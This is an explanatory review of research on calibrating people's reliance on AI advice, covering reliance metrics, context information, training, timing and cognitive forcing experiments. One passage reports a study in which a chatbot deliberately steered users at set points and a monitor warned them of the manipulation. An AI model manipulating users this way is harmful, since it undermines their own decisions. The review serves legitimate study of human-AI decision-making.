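# Context, training and timing as ways to calibrate people's reliance on AI advice

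## What appropriate reliance is and how it is measured

Appropriate reliance on AI means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers use the term for decisions in which a computer recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision, as when software marks a scan for a radiologist or rates a loan application for a bank clerk. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A change that reduces one can easily increase the other, so it matters how they are measured.

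If people made neither error, a person with an AI would outperform both the person alone and the AI alone wherever each is sometimes right when the other is wrong. On average, experiments do not find this. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found a similar result with mostly older, non-generative systems, so better technology has evidently not removed the difficulty.

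*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces this concern to the 1980s, when researchers noticed that users of computer decision aids accepted advice that was clearly incorrect or irrelevant. They called this automation bias, or automation-induced complacency. In the same period, operators who distrusted control systems and ignored their information contributed to several accidents. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a more recent case of automation bias, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Radiologists who read mammograms correctly about 80% of the time fell to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. The effect was smaller among more experienced radiologists but did not disappear.

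Anchoring is easy to confuse with reliance on AI advice, but it is a more general effect. The first answer a person considers pulls their final judgment towards it, whatever its source. An AI's answer can act as an anchor if it appears before the person has thought about the case, and so can the person's own first answer.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance is behavior that an observer can record, whereas trust is an attitude. Following research on automation, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines trust as the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In the paper's example, a bank customer may distrust an adviser but still conclude that the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular recommendation.

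In experiments, people's trust in AI does not always match their reliance on it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at set points. Those who trusted AI more followed the steering more often, but the correlation was only 0.22, so differences in trust accounted for about 5% of the variation in behaviour. A change in people's answers to a trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a method has changed what they do with advice.

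### When a person should follow the advice

Someone who cannot tell for certain whether advice is right has to go by probabilities. The computer scientist Q. Vera Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, writes the choice as a comparison of two expected payoffs. Let Pm be the person's estimate of the probability that the model is right, Ph their estimate of the probability that they themselves are right, R the reward for a correct final answer and L the loss from an incorrect one:

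Payoff from relying = Pm × R − (1 − Pm) × L

Payoff from not relying = Ph × R − (1 − Ph) × L

The difference between the two lines is (Pm − Ph) × (R + L). So long as it is better to be right than wrong, only the probabilities decide the matter, and the rule is to rely on the AI when it is likelier to be right than you are. The stakes drop out. They affect how much trouble the comparison is worth, which turns out to be important for explanations. (The simple rule assumes that all mistakes cost the same. A doctor for whom a missed cancer is far worse than a false alarm needs to weigh the two kinds of error separately.)

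Both probabilities refer to the case at hand. An AI that is right 80% of the time may be almost always right on some cases and very unreliable on others, and a person who could tell these cases apart could do better than either the AI or the person alone.

The rule also fits imperfectly with the definition of appropriate reliance. Suppose that, on a certain kind of case, the AI is right nine times in ten and the person six times in ten. The person should follow the AI every time, but the researcher will record over-reliance the one time in ten that the AI is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, cite Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's distinction between grading reliance by its outcome and grading it by the strategy behind it. Most experiments grade outcomes because the true probability for a single case is hard to determine, so some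 of the over-reliance reported in the literature is not the person's fault.

### Context, training and timing

There are three broad ways to help people apply the rule without explaining the AI's reasoning. One is to give them context information about how reliable the AI is, overall or in the present case, such as a statement that it is right in 87% of cases or a warning that it does badly on blurred images. If people believe this information, it corrects their estimate of Pm.

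User training is instruction or practice before a person uses the AI for real decisions. Training on one particular system, including where it does well and badly, is usually called onboarding. Training can correct Pm too, and it can also correct Ph, because people who practise with feedback learn how good they are themselves.

Timing interventions change when the advice appears without changing the information provided. An interface may show the advice together with the task (concurrent advice) or withhold it until the person has committed to an answer (an AI-second design, as opposed to AI-first). Timing also includes cognitive forcing, which uses interface features such as a delay to make people think before they can accept advice. The hope is that people will form some estimate of Ph instead of accepting the AI's answer by default.

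An explanation, by contrast, is information about why the AI gave a particular output, such as highlighted words in a text or a written rationale. Confidence scores are a borderline case, but they count as context information. A statement that the AI is 62% sure indicates how likely the answer is to be right without giving a reason for it. Vaccaro and colleagues also coded confidence scores and explanations separately in their 2024 meta-analysis. Some studies do class confidence scores as explanations, and like explanations, they arrive with each answer.

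### Why explanations disappointed

In many experiments, explanations of the AI's answers left over-reliance unchanged or increased it, apparently because people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Explanations had seemed likely to help because a person who sees bad reasons for an answer should become suspicious of it.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. They argued that in most earlier studies, reading the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little to gain from reading it. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it gave an explanation, it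 highlighted a path to that exit, and the path ran through a wall if the suggestion was wrong.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to over-reliance. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, because following a line with one's eyes is much quicker than solving such a maze. When the researchers replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right"), over-reliance rose back to about the level without any explanation. In another version, the path turned blue at the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. People also over-relied less when a correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. Explanations therefore reduced over-reliance only when they made checking the answer clearly easier than solving the task.

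This is good evidence about effort, but mazes are a favourable case because a path through a maze is close to a proof, and anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a hotel review or a list of influential features in a loan application don't prove that the AI's advice is correct, so people must still judge the case themselves.

To improve decisions, an explanation should also give people information they do not already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two earlier experiments. In one, on spotting deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions. In the other, on judging whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations contained hardly any new information about the right answer, so they could improve decisions very little, however carefully people read them.

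Meta-analyses disagree somewhat about whether explanations help. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together, and suggested that researchers put less weight on both. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) found that people did better with an AI that explained itself than without one, but that the explanations were not the main cause. In a 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI over working alone when it gave an explanation. That comparison was exploratory, with no correction for the number of features tested, and studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. Higher scores are also hard to interpret, because if the AI is better at the task than its users, anything that makes them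 accept more of its advice will raise their scores, whether or not they judge the advice any better.

### Two ratios and a worked example

To tell better judgment from mere acceptance, one needs to know what the person would have answered without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues get this from a two-stage design, in which people answer alone, see the advice, and answer again. They set aside the cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice agree, because there nobody can say whom the person relied on. From the disagreements they compute two ratios:

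Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the AI's answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person kept their answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance each range from 0 to 1. Low relative AI reliance indicates under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance indicates over-reliance. Someone who judged advice perfectly would score 1 on both, but this is impossible in practice because some AI errors follow no detectable pattern.

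An invented example shows how the ratios combine into a score. Across 100 yes-or-no cases, the person and the AI are both right in 48, only the AI is right in 32, only the person in 12, and neither in 8. Alone, the person would score 60 and the AI 80. In this example, people keep any answer the AI agrees with, their relative AI reliance is 0.75, and their relative self-reliance is 0.50. A designer then introduces a method that changes these ratios to 0.60 and 0.75, respectively.

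| Who is right at first | Cases | Finally right before the method | Finally right with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Only the AI | 32 | 24 | 19.2 |
| Only the person | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 76.2 |

In the 12 cases where the AI could lead the person astray, the method halves over-reliance, from six cases to three. But the score falls from 78 to 76.2, because people also turn down right advice in nearly five more cases. A paper that reported only the drop in over-reliance would present the method as a success. In the score, a change in relative AI reliance is weighted by 32 cases and a change in relative self-reliance by only 12, so a drop of less than 0.1 in the first ratio is enough to cancel the whole gain of 0.25 in the second. With a weaker AI, the weights would shift and the same method might raise the score.

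In both columns, the person with the AI does worse than the AI alone. Real experiments give similar figures. In one cited by Vaccaro and colleagues, people detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with an AI that scored 73%. In another with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people classifying photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with help. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Across their whole sample, people working with AI did better on average than either alone when the human was better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

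Schemmer and colleagues used their ratios to measure the effect of explanations, also with fake hotel reviews. Two hundred people each judged 16 reviews in the two-stage design. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw the words that had influenced it most. The AI was generally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half. With explanations, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while relative self-reliance changed little, from 72% to 69%. The researchers concluded that explanations had reduced under-reliance without simply making people more compliant, although the explanation group's final accuracy of 56% was not significantly higher than the same people's accuracy alone.

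They also took the 72% as a sign that people without explanations could recognise wrong advice. This is doubtful, because these people followed the AI in the other 28% of disagreements where it was wrong and in only 30% of those where it was right. That looks more like a general reluctance to switch than an ability to tell good advice from bad. The explanation group showed a larger difference, following the AI in 31% of disagreements where it was wrong and 39% where it was right. Neither ratio means much without the other, since a person who ignores all advice has perfect relative self-reliance.

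### Relying too much and choosing badly

Guo and colleagues turn this into a general method. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. They compare the person's score with those of a hypothetical rational decision-maker under different conditions.

The lower benchmark is the score from always following the person or the AI, whichever is better on average. The upper benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks the answer more likely to be right. A third score comes from a rational decision-maker who must accept the AI's answer as often as the real person did, but can choose in which cases. This score always lies between the person's actual score and the upper benchmark, and it can fall below the lower benchmark if the person accepts far too much or too little advice. The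 gap between the third score and the upper benchmark is the reliance loss, the loss from accepting too much or too little advice overall. The gap between the third score and the person's actual score is the discrimination loss, the loss from accepting advice in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues express both losses as fractions of the distance between the lower and upper benchmarks.

In the worked example, always following the AI scores 80. If the cases contain enough information to tell who is right every time, the best possible score is 92. Before the method is introduced, people side with the AI in 30 of the 44 disagreements. An ideal judge who sided with the AI equally often would score 90, so people lose 2 points through their reliance level and 12 through poor discrimination. With the method, they side with the AI in about 22 disagreements. An ideal judge would score only 82.2 at that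 level, so the reliance loss grows to 9.8 points while the discrimination loss shrinks to 6. The method makes people better at telling good advice from bad, but it also makes them accept far too little advice, and the second effect is larger. A designer who knew this would keep the method and look for a way to bring overall acceptance back up.

Applying the framework to published data changes some conclusions. Bansal and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test, along with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not help, and the team suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people accepted too much advice, but found that this lowered their scores very little. Accepting advice in the wrong cases lowered them much more. Telling these users to be more sceptical in general would hardly have improved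 their scores.

Fogliato and colleagues tested timing in an experiment where people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. One group saw the AI's recommendation with the question, and the other answered first and could then revise. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the re-analysis, answering first brought people's reliance level closer to the ideal but slightly increased their discrimination loss. Committing to an answer first seems to have reduced the AI's influence without helping people recognize bad recommendations.

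The third re-analysis concerns context information. Lai and Tan tested different aids for detecting fake hotel reviews, and people who were shown the AI's accuracy had a lower discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap of influential words. This is a little puzzling, because one overall accuracy figure cannot show which reviews the AI gets wrong. The AI was also so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers. Guo and colleagues call the experiment poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can complement each other.

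### Obstacles to a fair test

The two-stage design is itself a timing intervention. To compute either ratio, researchers must have people answer before they see the advice, and the Fogliato data suggest that answering first changes how much people rely on it. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, in which case the design produces some of the under-reliance it measures. This may partly explain the low relative AI reliance in the hotel-review study by Schemmer and colleagues. Their comparison between the two groups is still fair because everyone answered first, but it may not apply to people who see the AI's suggestion as soon as they open an application, before they have made up their minds.

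The problem is more serious when comparing concurrent with AI-second advice, because the concurrent group gives no first answer from which to calculate the ratios. Researchers then use simpler rates, such as the share of wrong advice that people accept. In the worked example, the AI is wrong in 20 cases. People accept its answer in 14 of them before the method and in 11 with it, but in eight of those cases they would have made the same mistake alone. The simple rate therefore combines the AI's influence with people's own errors. It also depends on the number of possible answers. Someone who guesses at random on yes-or-no questions will agree with about half of the wrong advice, and Vasconcelos and colleagues gave their mazes four exits partly to reduce this to a quarter.

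One way to avoid the problem is to have people answer every case alone in one sitting and then answer the same cases later with the AI, as in an illustrative design by Guo and colleagues. This puts time between the first answer and the advice, though people may remember what they said. Another way is to have a separate group answer the cases without AI. This shows how hard the cases are, but not what any particular person would have answered without the advice.

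Explanations cause a different difficulty, because many experiments on timing show one in every arm. Their designers thought of a delay or a required first answer as a way to make people engage with the AI's reasons, which is how Vasconcelos and colleagues describe cognitive forcing. Such an experiment can show what timing adds to an explanation, but not whether timing would work without one or works better than one. To find that out, researchers need at least four groups, one for each combination of explanation (present or absent) and timing (changed or unchanged). Practice raises the same issue less visibly. The maze and hotel-review studies gave all participants practice rounds with feedback before the main task, so even their control groups had received a little user training.

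Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments since 2018 that met the modest standard of measuring appropriate reliance through behaviour, and kept 22 of 729 search results. Twenty of the 22 used a two-stage or similar sequential design, so the evidence comes largely from people who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice. Twenty recruited novices, often crowd workers, nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven simulated the AI.

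Across these studies, Raees and Papangelis counted seven interventions that improved appropriate reliance, five that reduced it and six with no clear effect. Cognitive forcing and second opinions were among those that helped, while common kinds of explanation and displays of the AI's uncertainty made no difference. The tally is rough because each entry rests on one to three studies and the review does not pool effect sizes. Some of the "interventions" with a negative influence, such as a difficult task or a poor first impression of the AI, are also circumstances that no designer would choose. The studies also used different measures. Ten measured only whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice, ten used the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme that also counts cases in which the person and the AI agree at the start.

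All of these measures assume that a person either accepts or rejects the advice, and that someone knows the right answer. Neither assumption fits chatbots well. Liao points out that a user may adopt part of an answer, edit it, or take only an idea from it. It may also be unclear what counts as good advice. In her example, a job applicant has a chatbot write a cover letter. The applicant wants the letter to be persuasive, the employer wants it to be true, and the other applicants may care most about whether using the chatbot was fair.

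## Making people think before they accept a suggestion

Cognitive forcing began in medicine. Doctors often misdiagnose because they settle on a familiar pattern too early, even when they know enough to do better. Interrupting them at the moment of decision seems to help more than teaching them about such biases in advance. Clinical versions include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis becomes final, and rules that require the doctor to explicitly exclude an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice, and much of the later work on timing starts from its experiment.

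One argument for cognitive forcing draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. On this view, studying every explanation takes slow thinking, so people instead form a general impression of the AI, such as that it is usually right, and apply it to every case. Cognitive forcing should get them to read the explanations.

### The meal experiment

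Participants saw photographs of meals and had to reduce the carbohydrates in each meal. They picked one of about ten listed ingredients to remove, then picked a replacement with a similar flavour from a second list of about ten. Every meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrates than the others. A person who guessed would pick that ingredient about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

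The simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of meals. In the others, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the second-largest source, which was already low in carbohydrates. An attentive person could catch the error because the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, and the main source was missing from the list.

The experiment had six arms:

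- No AI: participants saw only the photograph and the two menus.
- Explanation: the AI's suggestion appeared at once, with the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements. For each replacement it gave the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour.
- Explanation with confidence: this was the same, except that when the AI was uncertain a line also stated how confident it was.
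- On request: the suggestion and explanation stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
- Update: participants made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- Wait: a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

The on-request, update and wait designs are all forms of cognitive forcing. On-request advice is the lightest, and is based partly on evidence that people resist unsolicited advice that contradicts them. Other researchers have since tried on-request advice in face matching. The update design is an AI-second design, so people must give their own answer before they see the AI's suggestion. The wait design requires nothing of people, but Buçinca and colleagues hoped they would use the half minute to form a guess and then check it against the explanation.

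The researchers recruited participants on Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk and kept 199 after removing 49 who repeatedly chose ingredients that were not on the plate. Most participants tried two designs, with 12 scored meals in each, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12. Each arm had only about 45 people, so the main analysis pooled the two designs with immediate explanations and compared them with the three forcing designs together. Within each pool, the arms did not differ significantly. The experiment is therefore evidence about forcing in general, but it is too small to rank a click, a first answer and a delay against one another.

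### What forcing gained and what it cost

The table shows how often people found the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Buçinca and colleagues do not report accuracy for the meals on which the AI was right, so the last row is a rough estimate based on their other figures and the AI's being right on three quarters of all meals.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
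| AI wrong: found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: chose the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| All meals: found the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right: found the right ingredient (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI gave wrong advice with an immediate explanation, fewer than one in ten people found the right ingredient, compared with about half of those working alone. Forcing made up a little under half of that difference and reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%. The remaining answers were people's own mistakes, which were about as common with forcing as with immediate explanations. On the stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, people were right 18% of the time alone, 3% with immediate explanations and 9% with forcing. Over-reliance on that measure fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance.

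Across all meals, people did about equally well with forcing and with immediate explanations. Forcing improved their performance by 19 percentage points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, but reduced it by an estimated five points on the three quarters where the AI was right, so the two effects nearly cancel.

If people had simply ignored the AI's advice at random, they would have lost more accuracy on the meals where it was right. To get from 8% to 27% on the meals where the AI was wrong, they would have had to ignore it 46% of the time and answer as they would have alone. Their accuracy on the other meals would then have fallen from 72% to about 57%, compared with an estimated 67% under the forcing designs. The figures are rounded and subject to sampling error, but the difference is large enough to suggest that forcing made people somewhat better at telling good advice from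 bad.

It failed to raise the score because the AI was much better at the task than the participants. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have found the right ingredient 75% of the time, far more often than participants did in any arm. With immediate explanations, people still missed the ingredient in 28% of the meals where the AI had correctly named it, which lowered their overall score by 21 percentage points. If they had matched their unaided accuracy on the meals where the AI was wrong, they would have gained only ten points. In this task, correcting under-reliance and inattention could have raised scores more than correcting the over-reliance that the study was designed to reduce.

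The balance looks different when people are as good as the AI. *Adaptive interventions for both accuracy and time in AI-assisted human decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and Doshi-Velez, 2023) reports pilot studies, each with 15 to 20 usable participants, in which people played doctors treating aliens. They used a list of rules to work out which medicine fitted the symptoms, and had to treat as many patients as they could in a fixed time. The best medicine earned a full point and a second-best one half a point. Without the AI, people scored 80% and took 66 seconds per patient. The AI would have scored 79%, and its recommendation was wrong or second-best in four cases out of ten.

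When people saw the AI's recommendation and explanation together with the question, they answered 13 seconds faster than when working alone, but no more accurately. When the recommendation was wrong or second-best, they gave the same answer as the AI 48% of the time. When they answered before seeing the recommendation, they did this 14% of the time, and they scored nine points higher overall than when working alone. The improvement was 17 points on hard questions and two on easy ones. Nobody who answered first switched to a wrong or second-best recommendation, so the 14% were all cases where people had already chosen the same medicine as the AI. The samples were very small, so the researchers left out significance tests.

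Answering first also took nine seconds longer per patient than working without AI, and 22 seconds longer than seeing the advice at once. That delay matters in an emergency room. Swaroop and colleagues suggest showing the advice immediately on easy questions and only after a first answer on hard ones, which requires a system that can tell the two apart.

### Forcing with an explanation attached

All three forcing designs in the meal experiment showed the explanation, and so did both advice conditions in the alien study, so the experiments test timing added to an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues intended this because they wanted people to engage with the explanation, but readers often take the result as evidence that forcing works where explanations fail.

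Because no group saw a suggestion without an explanation, the improvement from 8% to 27% could have at least two causes. People may have studied the list of recognised ingredients and noticed the omission, which would mean that forcing needs an explanation worth reading. Or the explanation may have been unnecessary because people looked harder at the photograph and relied on what they saw. The second cause is quite plausible in the update arm, where people had chosen an ingredient before any explanation appeared.

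### Who benefits and who objects

Need for cognition is a personality trait: how much someone enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. Psychologists measure it with a short questionnaire. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studies of advertising, health communication and skill learning consistently find that people who score high look for more information and process it more deeply. Buçinca and colleagues expected these people to benefit most from forcing, and worried that helping the already capable would widen the gap between users.

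They gave participants four questions from the standard scale and split them at the median score. The high scorers were already much better at the task, finding the right ingredient in 67% of all meals against 44% for the low scorers. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the high scorers' chance of finding the ingredient from 8% to 29%, and the low scorers' nearly as much, from 9% to 26%. The gains differed more on the stricter measure that includes the replacement. The high scorers rose from 2% to 11%, while the low scorers rose from 3% to 6%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

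The paper concludes that forcing people to think mostly helped those with a high need for cognition. This seems too strong. A significant result in one half of the participants and a non-significant one in the other is weak evidence that the halves differ, and they hardly differ on the simpler measure. The high scorers were not less prone to over-reliance either. When explanations were shown immediately, they chose the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the low scorers, who more often made some other mistake.

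In the experiment's best-known result about users' opinions, people liked the most effective designs least. The evidence is mainly correlational. When the AI was wrong, people who liked and trusted the system less did better, and people who found the task harder picked out the right ingredient more often. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to effort. They cite research in which students preferred passive lessons and believed they had learned more from them, although they had learned more from active ones. People notice extra work at once but may never notice the error it prevented. The correlation with trust could also arise because people who trust an AI accept more of its mistakes, even if no one minded being slowed down.

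In a direct comparison, people's wish to use the system frequently did not differ significantly between the forcing designs (3.62 on a five-point scale) and immediate explanations (3.78). They did rate the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). People with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking hard, trusted and liked the forcing designs less, even though they gained the most from them. People with a low need for cognition rated both kinds about equally. The researchers take this as a reason to try stricter forcing on the second group, who seem to mind it less than one would expect.

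Customers can leave if a delay annoys them, unlike crowd workers who have to put up with it in a 15-minute study. One expert interviewed for Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate such delays, but users of consumer products to abandon them however much they improve decisions. A possible compromise is to interrupt people only when it is likely to matter. Some researchers have since tried pauses that appear only when a user's trust is high.

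### Later tests

Forcing has not always worked in later studies. In an experiment that Vejandla and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with the help of biased AI recommendations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of that bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. The study measured whether biased advice distorted decisions, which is narrower than how often people accept wrong answers. The failure is still serious, because people most often recommend forcing for this kind of high-stakes judgment.

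Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found no benefit from forcing people to think in an experiment with a chatbot that tried to steer them. For some participants, a second program monitored the conversation and warned them when it detected manipulation. People without any help followed the chatbot's steering 72% of the time, compared with 54% for those who were warned as the manipulation happened. Those who also had to write a response to the warning followed it 63% of the time, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. With only about 30 people per group, the results can't establish that the written response did harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

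Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied forcing to AI plans, a newer kind of output that lists the intended steps of a task. Many AI tools now show users a plan before or alongside the finished work. Users can catch a misunderstanding by reading the plan, but they can also accept the plan without checking it. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or condensing a news article. For each task, participants read a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had written in advance. In three of the five tasks, the researchers had planted an error in the plan and carried it over into the draft. One plan left out an essential step, one contained an unsound step, and one contained irrelevant steps.

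Participants read the plan and the draft, then rated how ready the work was. Next, the "assumptions" group picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed in choosing it, either from a list of options or in their own words. The "what if" group named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted it as over-reliance when a participant's feedback showed that they had accepted a draft containing an error.

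Over-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the "what if" group, a significant difference. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and doing both exercises was no better than doing neither. The paper nevertheless presents the assumptions exercise as the most effective way to reduce over-reliance, although this comparison shows only that it worked better than the "what if" exercise.

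A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, reverses the raw result. The assumptions group had significantly lower odds of giving accurate feedback, less than half those of the control group, and the order of all four groups was the exact reverse of the raw order. The adjusted figures also show people being more accurate on the tasks with errors, whereas the raw figures show them being less accurate on those tasks. One simple explanation would be that the statistical model was predicting inaccurate feedback but its results were labelled as accurate feedback. If so, the assumptions group did do better than the control group. The paper does not discuss this possibility, and until someone checks the data, the experiment gives no firm answer on whether forcing improved people's judgment of the plans.

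In separate interviews, 12 people tried both exercises and the plain version. Six preferred the assumptions exercise and four the "what if" exercise. Several found that the questions made them go back to steps of the plan or source documents they had skipped. One person realised that the AI's plan favoured one stakeholder's point of view, which the task had not asked for. Another complained that the "what if" question interrupted their train of thought.

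### Why the results differ

"Cognitive forcing" covers designs that have little in common. Ghosh and colleagues describe the meal experiment as one that made users consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but its three forcing designs held the advice back instead. The exercises on writing plans came after people had read everything and made a first judgment, and the chatbot warnings came after the steering had begun. If anchoring is a large part of the problem, a question asked after the AI's answer comes late, because the answer has already influenced the person.

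The control groups differed as well. In the meal experiment, people who saw the explanation at once could accept it with two clicks. In the writing experiment, even the control group had to rate the draft twice and write feedback on it, and they could earn a bonus for high-quality feedback. They already had good reason to look for faults, so an extra question could make less difference.

Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose maze studies treat reliance as a trade-off between effort and benefit, suggest that forcing works by reducing the extra effort needed to check advice. Normally, accepting advice takes no effort and checking it does. But once someone has had to work out an answer, comparing it with the AI's takes only a moment. If this account is right, forcing should help where effort can expose the error. Effort could expose it in the meal task, where half the people working alone saw what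 the AI had missed. It is much less likely to when people are judging whether a stranger in distress will become violent. A biased recommendation can look reasonable in each case, since the bias only shows across many cases.

An earlier experiment on similar decisions counts somewhat against this explanation of the psychiatric result. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI their decisions were unbiased, so they had sound judgment to fall back on. When a biased AI told them what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged a feature of the case, without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased. People who feel unsure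 may give up a good first judgment as soon as a system tells them what to do, and changing how the advice is worded may protect them better than making them reflect on it.

Interrupting people also has drawbacks. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded security messages that appeared in the middle of another task, but paid more attention when the same messages came at a quieter moment. Requiring a written answer during a conversation may distract people from the conversation. The meal task had natural breaks, because each photograph involved a separate decision.

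It also matters whether the benefit comes from the pause itself or from the thinking people do during it. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in an experiment in which 398 people wrote a short essay on the four-day working week. In one group, a chatbot would only coach the writer until the essay contained a position and at least one supporting argument. After that it would also write text on request. A second group got the same chatbot, but the writing feature unlocked for each person when a matched person in the first group had earned it, however little the second person had done by then. A third group had an unrestricted chatbot from the start, and a fourth had no AI.

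Everyone then looked for errors in eight AI-written passages on the same subject, without AI help. Those who had earned access finished this task faster than those who had merely waited. They were about as accurate at spotting errors, and better at identifying the type of each error. They had also sent the chatbot more prompts while writing, so the restriction had not discouraged them from using it. The total time spent did not differ significantly between the groups.

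This evidence favours designs that ask people to contribute over designs that make them wait, but it has limitations. Su and colleagues recruited the waiting group later and separately, so people were not randomly assigned between the two groups. The passages also tested how well people check a text they have been told to check, but the experiment did not measure whether people who think first also reject more of a chatbot's bad advice while they are writing.

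## Seeing the AI's opinion before or after forming one's own

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice is the form of cognitive forcing that fits most easily into professional work, because a doctor, for example, has to record a diagnosis anyway. But the people who answered first in the meal and alien experiments were new to those tasks, whereas experts have settled ways of working and may already hold a firm opinion when the AI's answer appears. Two experiments with clinicians compared showing the AI's advice before and after they gave their own answer. Neither found the advantage for showing it after that the earlier results might suggest.

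### Radiologists and X-rays of dogs

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, recruited 19 veterinary radiologists who worked for the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. An AI gave its confidence in each finding, from 0 to 100%, and a red triangle flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight completed their answers first, then clicked a button to reveal the output and could revise their answers.

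The researchers deliberately included many images on which experts had disagreed. To determine the correct answers, they counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 other radiologists who had labelled the image had reported it.

Readers who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own confirmed 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who saw it afterward. If order made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 14. The gap is also a rough measure of anchoring, since a reader who agrees with a flag may have seen the same thing on the X-ray.

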